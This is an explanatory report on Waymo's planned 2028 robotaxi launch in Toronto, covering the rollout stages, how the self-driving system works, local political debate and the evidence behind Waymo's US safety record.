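# Waymo's plan for driverless taxis in Toronto by 2028

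## Waymo's plan for Toronto and how a robotaxi works

Waymo is the self-driving car company of Alphabet, which also owns Google. It runs robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software, in 15 cities in the United States. On 16 October 2026 it announced that Toronto would be its first Canadian city. In a blog post titled *Hello Toronto! Waymo is En Route*, Waymo (2026) said that people would first drive its cars around the city to map the streets. Trained specialists would then sit at the wheel while the company tested its system, and the first riders would follow in 2028.

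Waymo calls 2028 a goal and gave no other date for the later stages. It said that manual driving, in which a person drives and the automated system does not control the car, would start "in the coming days", and it chose Element Fleet Management, a Toronto company, to manage the fleet. It also mentioned its manufacturing partner Magna, an investment by the Canada Pension Plan's investment board, and its safety record in the United States, where, by its own count, it has had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers.

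Three governments have a role in Waymo's plan. The Province of Ontario runs the Ontario pilot, which lets approved owners test automated vehicles. Waymo already had the province's approval to take part when it made its announcement, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026). The federal government sets vehicle safety standards, and the City of Toronto manages local streets and licenses taxis and ride-hailing companies. In December 2025, the *Toronto Star* reported that Waymo was lobbying city hall about by-laws and regulations on automated driving, according to BetaKit's *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto* (2026).

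### From mapping to the first riders

During manual driving, a person drives the car while its sensors record the street. The first cars are electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, according to *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* (Vorano, 2026). They mainly produce a high-definition map, a detailed three-dimensional record of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. They also gather data on local driving conditions, according to *Waymo eyes Toronto launch in 2028. Here's what to know* (Casaletto, 2026). This stage doesn't show how well the software handles Toronto, because the software is not yet driving.

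Supervised testing starts to provide that evidence. The system drives while a trained person in the driver's seat, whom Waymo calls an "autonomous specialist", is ready to take over. Waymo calls this a validation period and wants to use it to show that the system can adapt to Toronto's driving conditions. The company uses the same method when it adopts a different car model. In July 2026, Waymo (2026) described driving Hyundai Ioniq 5s with a specialist present to validate its technology in that model for driverless operation. Every takeover is useful because engineers can replay the recorded scene and work out what the car would have done if nobody had intervened.

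In driverless operation, the system drives and nobody sits in the driver's seat. Waymo's Toronto post does not describe this as a separate phase, but Waymo promises a "fully autonomous" service, so the specialist has to leave the car at some point. Waymo then has to show that the system can finish whole trips and deal with faults and blocked roads without anyone on board to take over. BetaKit's headline said human drivers would be at the wheel until 2028, but Waymo did not say that. If Ontario permits it, cars could run with an empty driver's seat before they carry members of the public.

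In the last phase, the car carries riders, still with nobody at the wheel. Waymo is already collecting names in Toronto, and it would meet its 2028 goal even if the "first riders" were only some of the people on that list. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that in early September 2026 Waymo was opening its service gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up for access. Six weeks later, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone with the app could book a ride in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio.

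The Toronto timetable is slow by Waymo's standards. The company can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), though it moves much more slowly where a city or state lacks rules on robotaxis. When Waymo (2025) announced its London plan in October 2025, it expected riders there the following year. Toronto's first riders would come 14 to 26 months after Waymo announced its plan for the city. Waymo has not explained the longer wait, but the most likely reasons are Ontario's rules and the need to test in winter.

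Waymo's first phase was to start in the autumn of 2026, and residents were seeing the cars by early November. BNN Bloomberg described this phase as street mapping and test runs with a driver behind the wheel, so the circulating claim that test drives begin only in 2027 is wrong. The service is due in 2028, according to Waymo's own post. *Waymo Comes to Toronto* (Herger, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, incorrectly gave the year as 2027.

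### How the Waymo Driver works

The Waymo Driver is the company's name for the sensors, computers and software that drive its cars. While the car moves, the system measures the surroundings, works out where the car is, predicts what everyone nearby will do and picks a path. It repeats these steps many times a second.

A robotaxi measures its surroundings mainly with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Because each pulse travels out and back, the distance to an object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A pulse that returns after two millionths of a second has bounced off something 300 metres away. Many such measurements together form what Waymo (2021) described as a dense, highly detailed 3D view. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but it cannot distinguish a red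 signal from a green one. Cameras can, and they also pick up brake lights and the wording on signs. Radar sends out radio waves, which get through rain and fog better than light does, and it measures an object's speed directly from the change in frequency of the echo. Combining the sensors matters because conditions that blind one often leave another working.

The number of each sensor depends on the generation of Waymo's system. The fifth-generation system on the Jaguars has 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek. The sixth, as Waymo (2024) described it, has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of outside microphones that can pick up sounds such as sirens. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with the sixth generation, which it had designed for several vehicle models and for places with extreme winter weather. If the Toronto Jaguars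 carry the usual equipment for that model, the cars now mapping the city have the older fifth-generation sensors. The difference hardly matters for mapping, but it would matter for supervised testing, because results from one set of sensors do not automatically apply to another.

Waymo also gives different figures for sensor range, up to 300 metres on its Toronto page and up to 500 metres for the sixth generation. Even 300 metres is generous in a city, since a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes about 22 seconds to cover it. However, parked trucks and buildings will often block the view at much shorter distances.

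Next the system has to locate the car. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, and by more between tall buildings, while a traffic lane is only about three metres wide. According to its technology page, Waymo maps an area in detail before its system drives there, including lane markings, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks, and then matches the map with live sensor data instead of relying on GPS alone. In effect, the software looks for the position where the mapped kerbs and signs line up with those the sensors are measuring.

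The map also gives the position of a stop line or signal before any sensor can detect it, which leaves the software more capacity for things that move. But the map can become outdated as streets change. When a road crew shifts a lane overnight, the live sensor data has to override the map, and someone then has to update the map. Waymo (2020) presented its maps as the way to bring the system to new locations. This also means the company must survey a district before it can offer rides there, which is why the work in Toronto begins with mapping.

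The car has to plan for where things will be in a few seconds, as well as where they are now, so Waymo trains its software to anticipate the movements of pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a delivery van parked in the bike lane. The cyclist may stop behind the van or swing out into traffic, and a glance over the shoulder makes the second more likely. Prediction software typically assigns a probability to each possibility and revises it as new measurements arrive. In Toronto, the software will face situations that are rare in most of Waymo's current cities, such as passengers getting off a streetcar in the middle of the road and crossing a lane open to traffic to reach the sidewalk.

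The last step is choosing a path. Planning software of this kind generally compares many possible paths over the next few seconds, rejects those that would break a traffic rule or pass too close to someone, and ranks the rest by progress and comfort. The car follows the best one for a fraction of a second, then the cycle repeats with fresh data.

Sometimes the car has no acceptable path because a sensor has failed, a fire hose lies across the road, or the weather is worse than the system can handle. The car then has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means pulling over, or stopping in its lane if it has nowhere to pull over. It can also request remote assistance from a person outside the car, who helps over a data link. Stopping protects the people on board, but a car in a traffic lane can still hold up a streetcar or an ambulance.

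Waymo's system differs from the driver-assistance features in ordinary cars because it must stop safely without human help. The engineering body SAE International sorts automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road the whole time |
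| 3 | Drives within stated limits | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives within stated limits and stops safely by itself | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Waymo's system is at Level 4. Its operating limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, cover the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which Waymo designed it to drive. A Level 4 car can therefore be very capable in one district and unable to offer a ride in the next. The level describes the system's design, so a Waymo is still a Level 4 vehicle when a specialist is at the wheel during supervised testing.

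### Waymo's present scale

Waymo was operating in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as "up next", according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. In February it was serving six metropolitan areas. Counts vary slightly, as Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, counted Las Vegas as the sixteenth city in September, but Compton had counted 14 less than two weeks earlier, and Herger gave 15 by October.

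Ride numbers are less certain. In mid-October, Casaletto reported more than 500,000 paid trips a week and about 4,000 vehicles. The trip figure is probably a minimum, because Waymo's website already showed it in April. In February, when it announced a $16 billion funding round, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week, after 15 million in all of 2025.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, its busiest month yet in the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This is the most recent firm figure, and it covers only California, where Waymo reports its rides to the state's utilities regulator. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in February that the company would pass one million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of 2026. If California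 stayed at its September level, other states would have to provide more than 640,000 of those weekly rides.

As of late October, Waymo's list of cities in service included none outside the United States. In February the company named London and Tokyo as cities where it plans to operate, and Herger counts six European and three Asian countries where it is making preparations. Toronto is thus one of many cities that Waymo is trying to open at once, and the company still depends on investors and lenders to pay for the expansion. Hong reports that Waymo closed a $5 billion loan in October, its first debt financing, and that the Alphabet division it belongs to lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

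### Toronto so far

By 3 November 2026, 18 days after the announcement, residents had begun to see Waymo's cars on Toronto streets and raise safety concerns about them, according to MobileSyrup's *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries* (2026). Manual driving and supervised testing look the same from the sidewalk, since both involve a white SUV with roof sensors and a person at the wheel, so sightings give little indication of how far the work has gone. As of early December, Waymo had not announced a move from mapping to supervised testing, or any driverless run in the city.

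Waymo is not the first company to bring automated vehicles to Toronto under the Ontario pilot. Gatik, another Californian company, began rolling out 50 automated box trucks for the grocer Loblaw in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg. Those trucks carry goods, while a taxi service has to go wherever its passengers ask within its service area.

Waymo has not disclosed which area that will be. Its announcement also omits the size of the fleet, the fares and when a car will first drive in Toronto with an empty driver's seat. It doesn't specify a test that the system must pass before the specialists leave the cars, such as a number of kilometres or a maximum rate of takeovers. Without such a test, people outside the company cannot judge during 2027 whether the work is on schedule.

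## What supporters, opponents and advocates of city limits argue

Torontonians were arguing about Waymo months before it announced its plan. Some want governments to welcome the service, because they expect it to prevent crashes and to carry people who cannot drive. Others want Ontario to pause it until residents have had a say. A third group largely assumes the cars will come and wants Toronto to set limits before Waymo has many riders.

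Campaigners for a pause write to the province, which approves the testing. Advocates of limits turn to city council, which has less power over the cars but has to deal with the traffic. Supporters need the province's approval and would also like the city's goodwill.

### Welcome the service

Supporters argue that the sooner Waymo's cars replace human drivers, the fewer people will be hurt, and that a delay would therefore lead to avoidable injuries, even if the victims can't be identified. The City of Toronto's *Road Safety & Security* (2019), part of its plan for automated vehicles, attributed about 94% of serious crashes at least partly to human error, such as not paying attention to the road. On its Toronto page, Waymo says its system "never gets distracted or tired" and presents itself as a supporter of Vision Zero, the city's commitment to eliminating traffic deaths and serious injuries.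 Waymo also reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have in the American cities where it operates.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, made the same comparison with less enthusiasm. He told Forster (2026), in *A future of driverless rides draws closer*, that he is "concerned" about automated driving but "terrified" about human driving.

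The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Ice or a badly designed junction can contribute to a crash that is partly due to human error, and software makes its own mistakes. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on what automation could prevent than to a forecast. Zeeshan Qadri, president of AUVSI Maple Canada, an association for the uncrewed-vehicle industry, also claims more than Waymo does. He told Vorano that Waymo had reduced the accident rate in every city where it launched, though he granted that people would have had reason to worry about the cars' performance three or four years ago. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. That comparison does not show that whole cities have become safer, and Waymo's fleet is probably still too small to have had that effect.

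Supporters also argue that driverless taxis would give people with disabilities more independence. Waymo says it can expand mobility for people who "cannot or do not drive due to disability", and named five Canadian organisations it works with: BALANCE for Blind Adults, CNIB, Community Living Toronto, Connected Canadians and Epilepsy Ontario. Michelle McQuigge, BALANCE's chief executive, called the company's history with people who have lost their sight "encouraging" and praised it for approaching her organisation early.

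Driverless taxis would clearly help blind adults, who cannot drive and depend on transit, relatives or taxi drivers. Drivers sometimes refuse passengers with guide dogs, even though the law generally requires them to accept the dogs, and a robotaxi has no driver who could refuse. Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed Waymo's full opening in Houston in August 2026. In a statement that Waymo published, he said blind riders could hail a car "with confidence" because it would accept their dogs. People with epilepsy, who can lose their licences after a seizure, stand to benefit in a similar way.

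These statements come from organisations that speak for likely riders, and the Toronto organisation works with Waymo. They don't show how many disabled people use robotaxis, or whether those people now make trips they would otherwise have missed.

The accessibility case is much weaker for wheelchair users. Waymo's Toronto announcement does not mention wheelchairs, and the five organisations it names mainly serve people who are blind, have an intellectual disability or epilepsy, or are older and need help with technology. The Jaguars now mapping Toronto are ordinary SUVs without ramps. A person who cannot leave a powered wheelchair cannot ride in one, and a person with a folding chair would have no driver to help load it. Waymo's *Accelerate the deployment of autonomous vehicles in San Francisco*, an earlier open letter on the company's website, compared automated vehicles with paratransit,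 the door-to-door service that transit agencies run for disabled people, but said the gain in access depended on "critical partnerships and advocacy". The case is therefore strongest for people who cannot drive but can get into a car by themselves, while for everyone else it depends on vehicles that Waymo has not promised to Toronto.

The remaining argument is economic and predates Waymo's interest in Canada. According to BetaKit, the Toronto chapter of Build Canada, a group that publishes policy proposals, welcomed the announcement and had already published a memo urging the city to adopt self-driving technology early. The memo is titled *Autonomous cars are the future. Toronto should choose to be part of it*. The reasoning is that if the technology is coming anyway, Toronto can only choose whether to adopt it early or late, and a city that adopts it early has more to gain.

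The Toronto Region Board of Trade's *Getting Ready For Autonomy* (2020) argued for speeding up deployment in the region. The business group expected the region to gain leadership in a new industry, outside investment and highly skilled jobs. It also accepted that roads, kerbsides, safety regulations and insurance would have to change. Sarabia's *Advancing autonomous vehicles from research to deployment* (2020) argued that self-driving cars would help a region with a fast-growing population to expand smoothly.

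However, the Board of Trade was writing about a region that would develop the technology and attract the companies behind it, not just use robotaxis early. Waymo designs its system in California and has promised Toronto hundreds of jobs in maintenance, test driving, customer service and operations. Chamber of Progress, an American technology-industry policy group, has published larger estimates of the economic benefits for Canada. Waymo also claims that its cars will eventually make rides cheaper, according to The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, which adds that Waymo rides still cost more than Uber or Lyft, though the gap is shrinking.

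Most of these supporters have a stake in the outcome. Waymo would sell the rides. BALANCE works with Waymo, although it is unclear from the announcement whether any money is involved. Technology companies fund Chamber of Progress, and its backers have included Google, Waymo's sister company. AUVSI exists to promote the industry that Qadri was praising. BetaKit lists Build Canada among several "tech-associated groups" but mentions no tie between it and Waymo. Walker Smith, the least enthusiastic of them, speaks as an academic. Much of the praise therefore comes from people who would have welcomed Waymo in any case, though that does not make the argument wrong.

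### Pause it and consult residents

Technologists for Democracy, a volunteer group whose members mostly work in technology, formed in Toronto in June 2025 in response to the car-parts maker Magna's pilot of self-driving delivery vehicles. The group objected that the pilot involved recording pedestrians' faces. In April 2026 it began opposing Waymo. *Tell Doug Ford* (Khasir, 2026) lists five objections and includes the group's open letter, "Say No to Waymo", with a petition that goes to Ontario's Ministry of Transportation.

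The campaign's first objection is that a Waymo service in Toronto could put Canadians' data at risk. The campaigners argue that American technology companies share data with American law enforcement, and that Waymo is an American company whose cars record the streets they drive on. This objection applies earlier than the others because the cars collect images of the street from the first day of mapping, even with a person driving, whereas they cannot take fares from taxi drivers until they carry passengers.

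The campaigners fear that local taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers could lose their work to Waymo, and that the jobs that replace theirs could go to engineers in California and to low-paid data labellers and support staff in other countries. Data labellers mark up images and recordings so that software can learn from them. In August, Technologists for Democracy held a webinar with Earla Phillips, who has worked in ride-hailing for 11 years, and Camila Justino, a writer and researcher who also works as a data labeller.

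Drivers in Atlanta say the first of those losses has begun. According to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026), the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union reports lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo's service began there in June 2025, and wants city and state lawmakers to curb the expansion. The drivers' own reports don't show whether Waymo caused the losses or whether they came from something else, such as a change in Uber's pay rates or more people driving for the apps. Still, drivers would be the first to notice such losses.

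People outside the campaign also worry about jobs. blogTO's *Doubts loom over Waymo taking over Toronto streets with robo taxis* (2026) reports that Mayor Olivia Chow and Premier Doug Ford, who seldom agree, both expressed concern in April 2026 about the effect on local jobs. The article does not report either of them calling for a pause. Uber's head of policy in Canada, Laura Miller, was more optimistic, telling Casaletto that the future would be "hybrid", with human drivers and automated cars working side by side. Uber has an interest in both, since it depends on human drivers and has partnerships with more than 30 automated-vehicle companies, including Toronto's Waabi.

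The campaigners argue that people who can afford it would take a Waymo instead of the subway, and that the cars would add to traffic even when empty, because a robotaxi has to drive to its next passenger. People who still took the bus would then sit in heavier traffic, and the transit agency would have less fare revenue to run the service.

Peter Norton, a historian of transport at the University of Virginia, gave a related warning in the *Globe and Mail*. *A warning to Canada* (Norton, 2026) began with Mac Bauer, a Torontonian who races the city's streetcars on foot and had not yet lost. Norton argued that self-driving taxis fail to address "the real disease". If the streetcars are slow enough for a runner to beat, a new kind of taxi lets people who can afford it avoid the problem but does not fix it. Waymo's supporters could answer that the company is spending private money and that keeping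 it out would not speed up the streetcars. Norton's point would support a pause only if robotaxis also took something that transit needs, such as riders, road space or politicians' attention.

The fifth objection, that Ontarians have had no say, most directly supports a pause. Khasir points to reports of Waymo cars driving past school buses in Austin and of services shutting down during blackouts and heavy rain, and concludes that Ontarians "deserve a fair assessment of driverless taxis". This argument can hold without proof that Waymo would do harm, as long as the downsides might fall on people who never agreed to them and a service is easier to assess before it starts than to withdraw afterwards.

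Toronto's history makes that argument more persuasive. A *Toronto Star* opinion piece in December 2025 described the city's past with large technology companies as "cause for alarm" in its headline. The best-known case is Quayside, the waterfront district that Sidewalk Labs, another Alphabet company, planned and then abandoned in 2020 after a long dispute, partly about data.

By late July, the open letter to Ontario's Minister of Transportation had 133 signatures, according to Technologists for Democracy's *TfD Weekly* (2026). The signatories included three Uber drivers, a courier driver and a bus driver, along with software engineers, professors and urban planners. The transit riders' group TTCriders endorsed the letter, as did RideFair, a coalition of drivers, labour groups and transit activists, and the University of Toronto's Centre for Culture and Technology. The campaign is small for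 a city of about three million people, and *TfD Weekly* mentions more professionals than drivers among the signatories. Unease about cars with no one in the driver's seat is more common than the signature count suggests, judging by the November poll reported in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026).

The group's slogan, "Say No to Waymo," goes further than its request to governments. The group has invited signatures from anyone who opposes Waymo coming to Ontario, but on the day of the announcement it asked governments to pause the rollout and consult residents, according to BetaKit. Governments could still approve the service after a pause. The campaign page does not specify how long the pause should last or what result would end it. Without such a condition, a pause could go on indefinitely, and supporters of Waymo's plan will treat it as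 a ban.

Opponents in Washington State are more definite. *An Open Letter on Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles in Washington* calls robotaxis "unsafe, unproven, discriminatory, job-killing, unpopular, and unnecessary" and urges regulators to deny permits and require a human safety operator in every vehicle. An operator requirement in Toronto would allow Waymo's mapping and supervised testing but prohibit the driverless service it wants to launch. It would also preserve most of the cost that automation is supposed to remove, because each car would still need a paid operator.

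### Set limits before the service grows

John Michael McGrath, a journalist at the Ontario public broadcaster TVO, agrees with much of what opponents say about traffic but draws a different conclusion. In *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Can the city learn from past mistakes?*, written four days after the announcement, McGrath (2026) argued that more cars would not solve any of Toronto's problems, whether people or computers drive them. But he considered that objection politically useless. The provincial government broadly favours automated vehicles, and it defended its removal of bike lanes in court as part of a policy of putting more cars on the road. Since Toronto probably cannot keep Waymo out, McGrath thinks the city should decide what it can control.

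McGrath argues that the city should act quickly because companies like Uber gain political power as they grow. They start small, and governments see little need for rules. By the time the problems are large enough to regulate, the company has enough users to mobilize against politicians who propose limits. McGrath cites Uber and TikTok, which urged its American users to telephone Congress in 2024 when legislators moved to force its sale. On this reasoning, regulation is easiest before a service has any riders. McGrath wanted the city to start as soon as possible after the municipal election of October 2026, and he suggested capping the number of cars downtown at busy times or charging driverless cars through the city's licensing powers.

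Toronto faced a similar situation with Uber, which began its low-cost service there in 2014 with drivers who did not hold taxi licences. The city went to court to stop it, lost in 2015, and passed rules that legalised it in 2016. By then many residents used the app, and a ban was no longer realistic. When a Senate committee published a report on automated vehicles in 2018, Senator Dennis Dawson said that cities had been "ill-prepared" for ride sharing and that Canada must not repeat the mistake, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

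Uber kept lobbying council after the rules were in place. It has done so more than 4,000 times in ten years, or more than once a day on average, according to *In the fight for public transit*, which cites the city's lobbyist registry. The article is an opinion piece in the socialist newspaper *People's Voice* and favours a cap on ride-hailing licences. The total reflects how hard Uber worked but doesn't measure how often council changed its mind as a result.

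Waymo has begun gathering supporters earlier than McGrath assumes. The sign-up form for news of the service on its Toronto page includes a box that reads "Contact me to support bringing Waymo to my city", so Waymo can build a list of residents willing to speak up for it at least a year before it carries anyone. It did something similar in California, where the San Francisco open letter on its website supported its application to the state's utilities regulator. Collecting supporters is ordinary politics, and Technologists for Democracy does it too. But some of the pressure McGrath expects from riders could begin before there are riders, which strengthens his case for an early start and suggests that the easy period may be shorter than he thinks.

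The City of Toronto's *Testing Automated Vehicles in Toronto* states that Toronto has no by-laws specifically about automated vehicles. In its 2019 plan, the city promised to encourage systems "that are proven to create a net benefit to road safety and security". Read strictly, this promise puts the burden of proof on the company, which is close to what advocates of limits want, but it gives the city no power over unproven systems.

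City councillors faced that difficulty with Magna's delivery vehicles. The province had already given its permission, so the vehicles were coming to their wards despite their objections. Toronto Life's *Self-driving cars are taking over Toronto's streets* reports that Alejandra Bravo worried that the vehicles were untested, Gord Perks feared accidents and Dianne Saxe complained about the province's lack of transparency. None of the three was proposing an early limit like McGrath's.

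Some researchers and officials who want rules also want more supervised testing, so that governments can find out what they need to regulate. The University of Toronto's CATTS, a research centre on automated and transformative technologies, urged a city committee to support "continued and expanded" testing, along with community engagement and what it called regulatory foresight. City staff took a similar position in October 2024, when Ontario was considering extending its pilot. In *Comments from the City of Toronto (COT) on the Proposed Extension*, Curtis (2024) told the province that an extension would be a chance to gather data on how automated vehicles affect a complex city, and included staff's recommendations for improving the programme.

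The Canadian commentary site Metaviews (2026) argues that such rules would also benefit companies. It proposes that regulators certify each driving system for stated speeds, places and conditions, make the certified operator liable and require incident reports. A new company would then know what standard to meet, and insurers and buyers could trust a system that met it. This answers the complaint that early regulation scares off innovators, provided the rules come early enough for companies to design for them.

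If council set a cap in 2027 without knowing Waymo's fleet size or service area, it would partly be guessing. A cap that was too high would have no effect, while one that was too low could keep out a service that prevents injuries. Council could start with a low cap and raise it as evidence arrives, but that works only if the city can see the evidence. The precedent from ride-hailing is poor. Council voted in December 2021 to publish anonymised trip records, but according to *Legislated Poverty*, by the RideFairTO Coalition and Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario, the city had still not done so when the two groups were writing, ahead of a by-law review due in late 2024. That delay was apparently at city hall, so starting on by-laws sooner would not have fixed it.

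The comparison with Uber is also imperfect. Waymo applied to the province before putting cars on the road, whereas Uber started operating first and argued about permission afterwards. A government that grants permission in advance can attach conditions without taking a service away from anyone, but that advantage belongs mainly to Ontario rather than the city.

McGrath accepts that Ontario could also overrule council, as it has on bike lanes and speed enforcement. But he doubts that the province's support for Waymo is secure. Waymo's cars drive more cautiously than most people, which annoys the motorists behind them, and McGrath considers the premier very sensitive to annoyed motorists. If he is right, the users Waymo can mobilise may have to compete with equally vocal drivers whom the premier already listens to.

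### The facts in dispute

Supporters' main argument is safety, which depends on whether Waymo's American crash record would hold on streets with streetcars, cyclists and snow. If it would, advocates of a pause have to justify the injuries that each month of delay would fail to prevent. If nobody can tell until the cars have driven through a few Toronto winters, the disagreement is about how much supervised testing is enough and who should judge the results.

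The groups disagree about how Waymo's passengers would otherwise travel, which affects how much traffic the service would add. Someone who switches from Uber would add little congestion, but someone who switches from the subway would add a car to the road, and empty trips between passengers would add more traffic. The groups also disagree about how many drivers would lose income, how quickly, and whether the new jobs would be in Toronto. The accessibility argument depends on how many disabled people could use the vehicles Waymo brings to the city. The privacy objection depends on what the cars record, where Waymo keeps the data, and who can compel the company to hand it over.

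Apart from questions about the cars, advocates of limits need to know which powers Toronto has over robotaxis, whether the province would leave those powers in place, and whether limits become harder to impose once people ride every day. Campaigners for a pause assume that residents would want to wait if asked, while Waymo's supporters assume that residents would change their minds after a few rides.

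## Whether Waymo's American safety record would hold in Toronto

Waymo's safety case for Toronto rests mostly on the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes cited in its announcement. The figure comes from comparing more than 400 million driverless kilometres with human driving in the same cities. Independent researchers using other methods also find fewer crashes, though the reduction is usually smaller. Whether Toronto can expect a similar reduction depends on what Waymo counts in the comparison and how closely Toronto's streets resemble those where it collected the data.

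### How Waymo arrives at 95%

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that they had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Waymo's percentages imply about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones, apparently two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

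The crash count comes from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. For crashes with an alleged serious or fatal injury, Waymo requests the police report. It counts the crash if police recorded anyone involved as killed or incapacitated, regardless of who was at fault or which vehicle the person was in.

The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the distance people drive. For this benchmark, Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, which have different risks and where its cars have driven relatively little. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits someone else's car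 after 100 miles has the same record as either of them, but counting crashes would make its crash rate look twice as high as theirs.

Waymo then adjusts for location by giving more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, which have more crashes per kilometre than quiet ones. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the figures for human driving are annual averages.

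| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
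| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Three crashes are very few to calculate a percentage from. A standard confidence interval for a count of three, against 58 expected, puts the true reduction between roughly 85% and 99%. Even 85% would be a very large improvement. The figures for airbags and all injuries are based on many more crashes, so 82% is a more reliable guide to how the cars compare with human drivers.

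Some of Waymo's choices make its record look worse compared with human drivers. It adds an estimate of unreported human crashes to the benchmark for all injuries, but not to the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbags, although people probably report those crashes less completely than Waymo does. Other choices could make its record look better. Waymo would not request the police report for a crash it recorded as causing only a moderate injury, even if police had rated the injury as serious. It also lists a case as "unknown" if the police report has not arrived by publication. Because the count includes only three serious crashes, a few such cases would matter.

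### Evidence from outside the company

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 7.1 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A second paper in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction in the second paper was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Peer reviewers examined the method, but the newer totals on Waymo's website are the company's own updates.

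In a different test, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims, which avoids the problem of crashes that nobody reports to police. The first study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. The second, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This makes it unlikely that Waymo does well only because its cars are newer than average.

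The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports that companies filed on automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, they had 736 left. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to police, leaving aside the vehicle's expensive sensors and well-known brand.

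That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymos in about 80 million kilometres, or 0.8 per million kilometres, compared with 2.5 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The preprint is only partly independent of Waymo. It uses the company's mileage data and descriptions of its own crashes, and two of its authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. But IIHS chose its own benchmark and its own criteria for which crashes to count.

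Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on just two crashes.

San Francisco matters most for Toronto because it is the densest of these cities, but the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there depends heavily on how the benchmark is adjusted. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is about 0.4 injury crashes per million kilometres. Its benchmark is about 4.2, while the one that Teoh and colleagues used is about 0.8, because it covers a much wider area that includes Oakland and makes no allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer comparison for a fleet that works in the centre of the city, and its rate is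 below both.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, while 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody on board. Jang studied crashes across all American operators of automated vehicles and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that its airbag figures show a similar improvement. That is a good answer, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty cars.

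Jang compared the types of crash instead of their frequency. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Jang used a language model to classify the written crash reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking one, but the model classified it that way in only 7. Operators write the reports, and their wording seems to have skewed the results. The IIHS researchers read the reports themselves, but they too depended on the operators' accounts.

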